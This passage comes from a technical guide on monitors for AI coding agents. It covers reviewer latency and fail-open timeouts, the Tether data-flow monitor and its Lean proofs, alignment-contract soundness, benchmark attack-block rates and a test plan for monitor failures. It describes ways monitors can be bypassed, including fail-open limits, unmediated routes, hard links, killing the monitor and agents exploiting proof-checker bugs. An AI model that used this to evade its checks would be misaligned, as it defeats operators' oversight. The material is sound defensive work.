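The reviewer is busy 75 per cent of the time, so an average verdict takes 12 seconds instead of 3. A sixth agent raises the average to 30 seconds. With a seventh, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can judge them. Each agent stops to wait for its verdict, so the queue can't grow forever, but all seven will slow down to the reviewer's pace.

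Running more reviewers in parallel shortens the queue. Judging requests in batches also raises throughput, but can make each request wait longer. The *AgentRedBench* classifier took about 20 milliseconds per item in batches of 32, half its usual time, so a full batch took about 640 milliseconds. Batching is therefore better suited to checking logs later than to reviewing commands an agent is waiting to run.

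A slow monitor also gives people a reason to stop using it. A developer who loses ten minutes on a short task may switch to a mode that skips review. A time limit can also cause commands to skip review, even if nobody chose that. If the limit is 10 seconds and the monitor fails open, the sixth agent in the example would push many verdicts past the limit, and those commands would run unchecked on the busiest days.

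It's better to reduce how much the reviewer has to judge than to raise the time limit, which only makes the agents wait longer. If fixed rules can settle everything except the task's 10 irreversible tool calls, review takes 30 seconds instead of 600.

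## Proving and testing that the monitor works

A monitor can run in the right place, with locked rules and a sensible response to outages, and still contain a mistake. Anderson's third requirement was that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test completely. To apply this requirement, an operator first has to identify everything the mechanism includes.

### Listing the trusted computing base

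An operator can list a monitor's trusted computing base by tracing one forbidden action from the model's proposal to its effect. At each component along the way, the operator asks whether a fault there could let the action through. The operator asks the same about anything that can change those components, such as an update service or an administrator's login. A component that could only block or delay the action can stay off the list.

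Suppose the forbidden action is deleting the production volume, and the company moves its check outward in two steps.

| Where the check runs | What the operator no longer has to trust | What the operator now has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | (starting point) | The harness and its libraries, the developer's account, the kernel, every other route to the provider |
| Proxy under a separate account, holding the only token | The harness, the shell and the agent's tools | The proxy's code for decrypting and reading requests, its token store, the separation between accounts |
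| The same proxy on the host of a virtual machine | The kernel that runs the agent's commands | The hypervisor and its simulated devices, the host's operating system, the accounts that administer the host |

Each move removes something the agent could attack directly, but the list may grow. Even if the hypervisor is small, the host's general-purpose operating system has millions of lines of code.

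The move can still be worthwhile, because the agent reaches the host only through a few narrow channels. It therefore helps to record what data each component receives from the agent, as well as the component's size. The proxy's code for reading requests may be short, but it handles text the agent wrote, so a flaw there is more dangerous than one in a host driver the agent can't reach.

### Tether's file layer and labels

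Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for coding agents that comes with machine-checked proofs about its rules. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Tether handles each shell command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable file layer over the real folders, so any changes stay in the layer.
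2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds outgoing requests.
3. It translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading a file, copying a file or uploading one.
4. It checks the actions against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether merges the changes into the real folders. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy forwards or drops each request while the command is running, based on what the command has done so far. *Kairos*, like Tether, holds file changes in a layer, but Tether decides after every command and uses only fixed rules.

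The policy labels every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in order of increasing confidentiality. In the paper's example, a company's inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The agent may read the inventory and upload reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. One rule allows an upload only if the file is labeled Public.

| Step | What the agent does | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
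|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Uploads the report with the same command as in step 1 | Sensitive | Deny |

A check on the command's text can't separate step 1 from step 3. Tether can, because a copy takes its source's label:

label of the copy = label of the source ⊔ label of the destination folder

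The symbol ⊔ gives the stricter of the two labels. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the inventory's label carries over each time. A report copied from a public template stays Public, and the agent can upload it.

Rules that search a history of past events have more trouble here. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, Amazon's policy language, which needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, that makes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, none of which detects a chain of five.

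Tether can't follow information through the model itself, so when a command prints a file, Tether raises the label on the agent's whole context. Anything the agent then writes from that context gets at least the same label. Likewise, if a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first.

### What Lean checks and what it takes on trust

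Some of the proofs concern the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. Others establish seven properties of the 24-rule policy that the researchers used in their tests, including that Secret data never enters the agent's context. These properties hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

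All of these proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover Tether's translation into those actions. If the translation misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label, and the policy, applied correctly to that label, allows an upload that should be blocked. The researchers therefore tested the translation with *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a chain of file movements and computes the labels and verdict that should result. It then carries out each movement by a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy or a direct transfer inside the kernel, and compares Tether's result with the expected one.

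They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

The paper lists a trusted computing base much larger than the policy. It includes the host's kernel, the system-call tracer, the file layer's driver, the proxy, the translation code, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. The researchers exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes.

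Lean belongs on that list because its own runtime can have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had a Claude agent attack a compression program that came with Lean proofs of correctness. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, which every such proof assumes is sound, and a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers.

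The proof checker has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates another, which affected stable versions up to 4.33.1. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger bugs like these, but an agent that writes the proofs for its own monitor could search for one. A second, independently written checker reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since The Lean Language Reference also records a false proof that both Lean and one such checker accepted.

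### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in simulated production environments. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions. They tested auto mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

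| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode, with policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode, default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
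| LinuxArena | Auto mode, with policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The perfect scores cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. By the researchers' count, 28.2 per cent of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the second depended on what the content meant, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Rules about data flow can't catch these cases. Another 36.3 per cent and 71.5 per cent, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can block both outright but can't yet follow data through them, and a coding agent that works on a web application needs to use both.

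The false-alarm rates may also be higher on new work, because the researchers refined the policy by testing it repeatedly on benchmark runs. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, often during package installation. Another 17 came from reads of protected files. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

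When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means that most alarms are false. If one task in 1,000 includes an attack, as in the earlier example, a million tasks produce 1,000 correct blocks and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one block in 51 is correct.

Tether would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if somebody had labelled the token's file as secret. Its abstract action for sending a request records the destination but not the operation, so a rule can block all requests to the hosting provider but can't block only deletions. Tether would have treated a forgotten token in an unlabelled file as public data.

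### A theorem that assumes nothing about the model

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a more general result about monitors that block actions. In their example, a security firm uses an agent to test a client's website. A *contract* lets the agent fetch pages from the client's subdomains, using at most 10,000 requests in total, and report its findings only to the firm's dashboard.

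The monitor allows an action if it passes five checks: the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of action, the contract doesn't forbid it, the running total stays within budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. Let P be any finite sequence of proposed actions, and let Run(P) be the actions that the monitor lets through. The *soundness theorem* states that Run(P) satisfies the contract for every P. The proof goes one action at a time:

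- Before the first action nothing has happened, so the record satisfies the contract.
- If the monitor refuses the next action, the record doesn't change.
- If the monitor allows it, the action has just passed all five checks against the record so far, so the longer record satisfies the contract too.

Because P can be any sequence, the proof covers a model that an attacker has hijacked or one that is trying to break the rules. If a page redirects the agent to a similar-looking address outside the client's domain, the monitor refuses the request, regardless of why the model made it.

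The proof is short because it relies mostly on assumptions. It assumes that every real effect produces a correct description for the monitor to judge, that the description reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and that a refused effect doesn't happen. It also assumes that the description includes every disclosure the operator wants to control. David and colleagues call these "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas", meaning that Lean doesn't check them. The theorem no longer applies if, for example, a tool can bypass the monitor.

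The assumption that descriptions are correct is easy to break. In the paper's version for web testing, the description of a network request includes its destination and method but not its path or body. A GraphQL query and a GraphQL deletion could therefore have identical descriptions, and a provably sound monitor would have to allow both or refuse both. To distinguish them, the operator would have to add the operation and the volume to the description, and trust the code that extracts them.

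That code can work only where it can read requests, so a contract that mentions methods needs a check either in a proxy that decrypts requests or at a point before they are encrypted.

Checking each tool in advance wouldn't avoid these problems. David and colleagues point out that a tool could simulate another program and send a forbidden request if that program ever finishes. Deciding whether the tool is safe would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case.

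### What a proof leaves open about placement

Even if the company has proved that its policy never allows a production volume to be deleted, the agent may still be able to kill the monitor, reach the provider by another route, or carry on when the monitor stops answering. The monitor may also have loaded a different policy from the one in the proof.

David and colleagues' Lean files include a small model of a deployment, which counts as safe if its mediation flag is true. Lean can prove what follows from the flag, but somebody has to inspect the real network to find out whether the flag should be true.

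*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The attacker must not be able to make the real agent do anything that the reference agent couldn't also do. This property allows an injected change of payee on an invoice, because an attacker who writes the invoice could have named that payee anyway. The proofs assume the monitor can be trusted and don't cover availability, side channels or the timing of effects, so they can't show what happens when the monitor crashes.

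### Preparing the tests

The running example is an agent that works in a virtual machine. On the host, a proxy holds the only production token and checks each request with a monitor. If the monitor returns no valid response, the proxy refuses any request that would change something outside the virtual machine. The agent may keep working in the project folder for ten minutes, and then a small program on the host pauses the virtual machine.

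The company should test a copy of this arrangement with a separate hosting account that contains only empty volumes. Each attempt should target a uniquely named volume, such as test-017, so the tester can match the attempt with the provider's records. A script should propose the actions because a model might decline to.

*Ring-0 by Default* counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the attempt took place, and excluded runs that failed for unrelated reasons. Without these checks, a typo in the test script could look like a successful defence. The tester should also run each attempt once with a rule that allows it. If the test volume survives that run too, something other than the monitor is stopping the deletion.

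### Making the monitor fail

In each of these tests, the script asks the provider to delete a test volume while the monitor is in trouble.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the monitor's process | The proxy refuses the deletion, and the virtual machine pauses after ten minutes |
| Hang | Suspends the process, so that it keeps its connections but never replies | The same, once the proxy's time limit passes |
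| Overload | Sends three times as many requests as the monitor can judge | Requests wait or fail, and none goes ahead without a recorded verdict |
| Corrupt reply | Substitutes an empty reply, half a message or a server error | The proxy refuses the deletion every time |
| Wrong approval | Substitutes a genuine approval for a different volume | The proxy refuses the deletion because the approval doesn't match |
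| Late approval | Delays an approval until after the time limit | The volume remains, and the proxy discards the approval |
| Restart | Starts the agent first and the monitor a minute later | The agent waits for the monitor, and no deletion refused earlier goes ahead by itself |

The wrong approval is a harder case than the corrupted and missing replies in *Ring-0 by Default*, because nothing about the message looks broken.

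### Trying every route and every lock

The next tests run with the monitor working and a rule in place that forbids the deletion. The 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues listed are a good starting point. The tester removes any path the company doesn't support, confirms that it is closed, and tries a harmless marked action through each of the others.

| Route | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shell command that uses the proxy | The proxy refuses it and logs one entry |
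| Built-in web tool or local tool server | The same |
| Script that ignores the proxy settings | The connection fails, or the provider rejects the request because it has no valid token |
| Background or scheduled job that acts five minutes after the tool call ends | The same as for a shell command or script, depending on the route it takes |
| Code that the deployment job would run | The job waits until a person approves the change |
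| Deletion of a marked file in the project folder | The file disappears, but the copy outside the virtual machine survives |

Some tests, like the one in the last row, should end with the action succeeding. The company has chosen to rely on a backup in that case, so the test has to show that the backup works.

The final tests check that the agent can't change the monitor. From the host, the tester first records hashes of the monitor's program, libraries, rules, public key and start-up files, along with the latest hash in its log. A script running under the agent's account then tries to stop the monitor, write to any of those files it can reach, remove a log entry, and log in to the host with every credential in the virtual machine. Every attempt should fail. Afterwards, the file hashes should be unchanged, and the log should still contain all its earlier entries.

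The tester also gives the monitor an older policy with a valid signature, which the monitor should reject because of its version number. Both machines then need a restart and another check, because a change to a start-up file has no effect until the machine restarts. The hash comparison has to happen on the host, since an agent that had taken over the virtual machine could report the old hashes.

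### What repeated passes show

Suppose the monitor passes the overload test five times out of five. *Ring-0 by Default* uses a standard method, the Wilson interval, to estimate how low the true pass rate could be. When all *n* runs pass, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is

n ÷ (n + 3.84)

For five runs this gives 0.57. A monitor that fails one time in ten would pass all five runs 59 per cent of the time, so a test this short would usually miss the fault.

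| Passes without a failure | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 96.3% |
| 381 | 99.0% |
| 3,838 | 99.9% |

To support the miss rate of 0.01 in the earlier worked example, a company would therefore need to block 381 attacks without a miss. Tether's 344 blocked attacks give a lower bound of 98.9 per cent on the block rate, but the formula assumes independent attempts drawn at random from the attacks the monitor will face. The 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest pursue only four goals, so they provide less evidence than 199 unrelated attacks would. An attacker also doesn't choose methods at random, and will keep using any that works.

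Repeating a test is most useful when timing, load or a model's choices can change the result, as in the overload and restart tests. A hook that lets actions through when its script is missing will do so every time, so one run is enough to expose the fault. For fixed rules like this, it is better to spend the time testing another route, permission mode or type of failure.

The company also has to repeat the tests whenever it updates the harness, the monitor or the network settings. Twenty automated tests of two minutes each take 40 minutes, so running them every week is practical. Running one of them 381 times takes nearly 13 hours, so the company might reserve that many runs for the few tests where timing matters and a failure could lead to the loss of the database.
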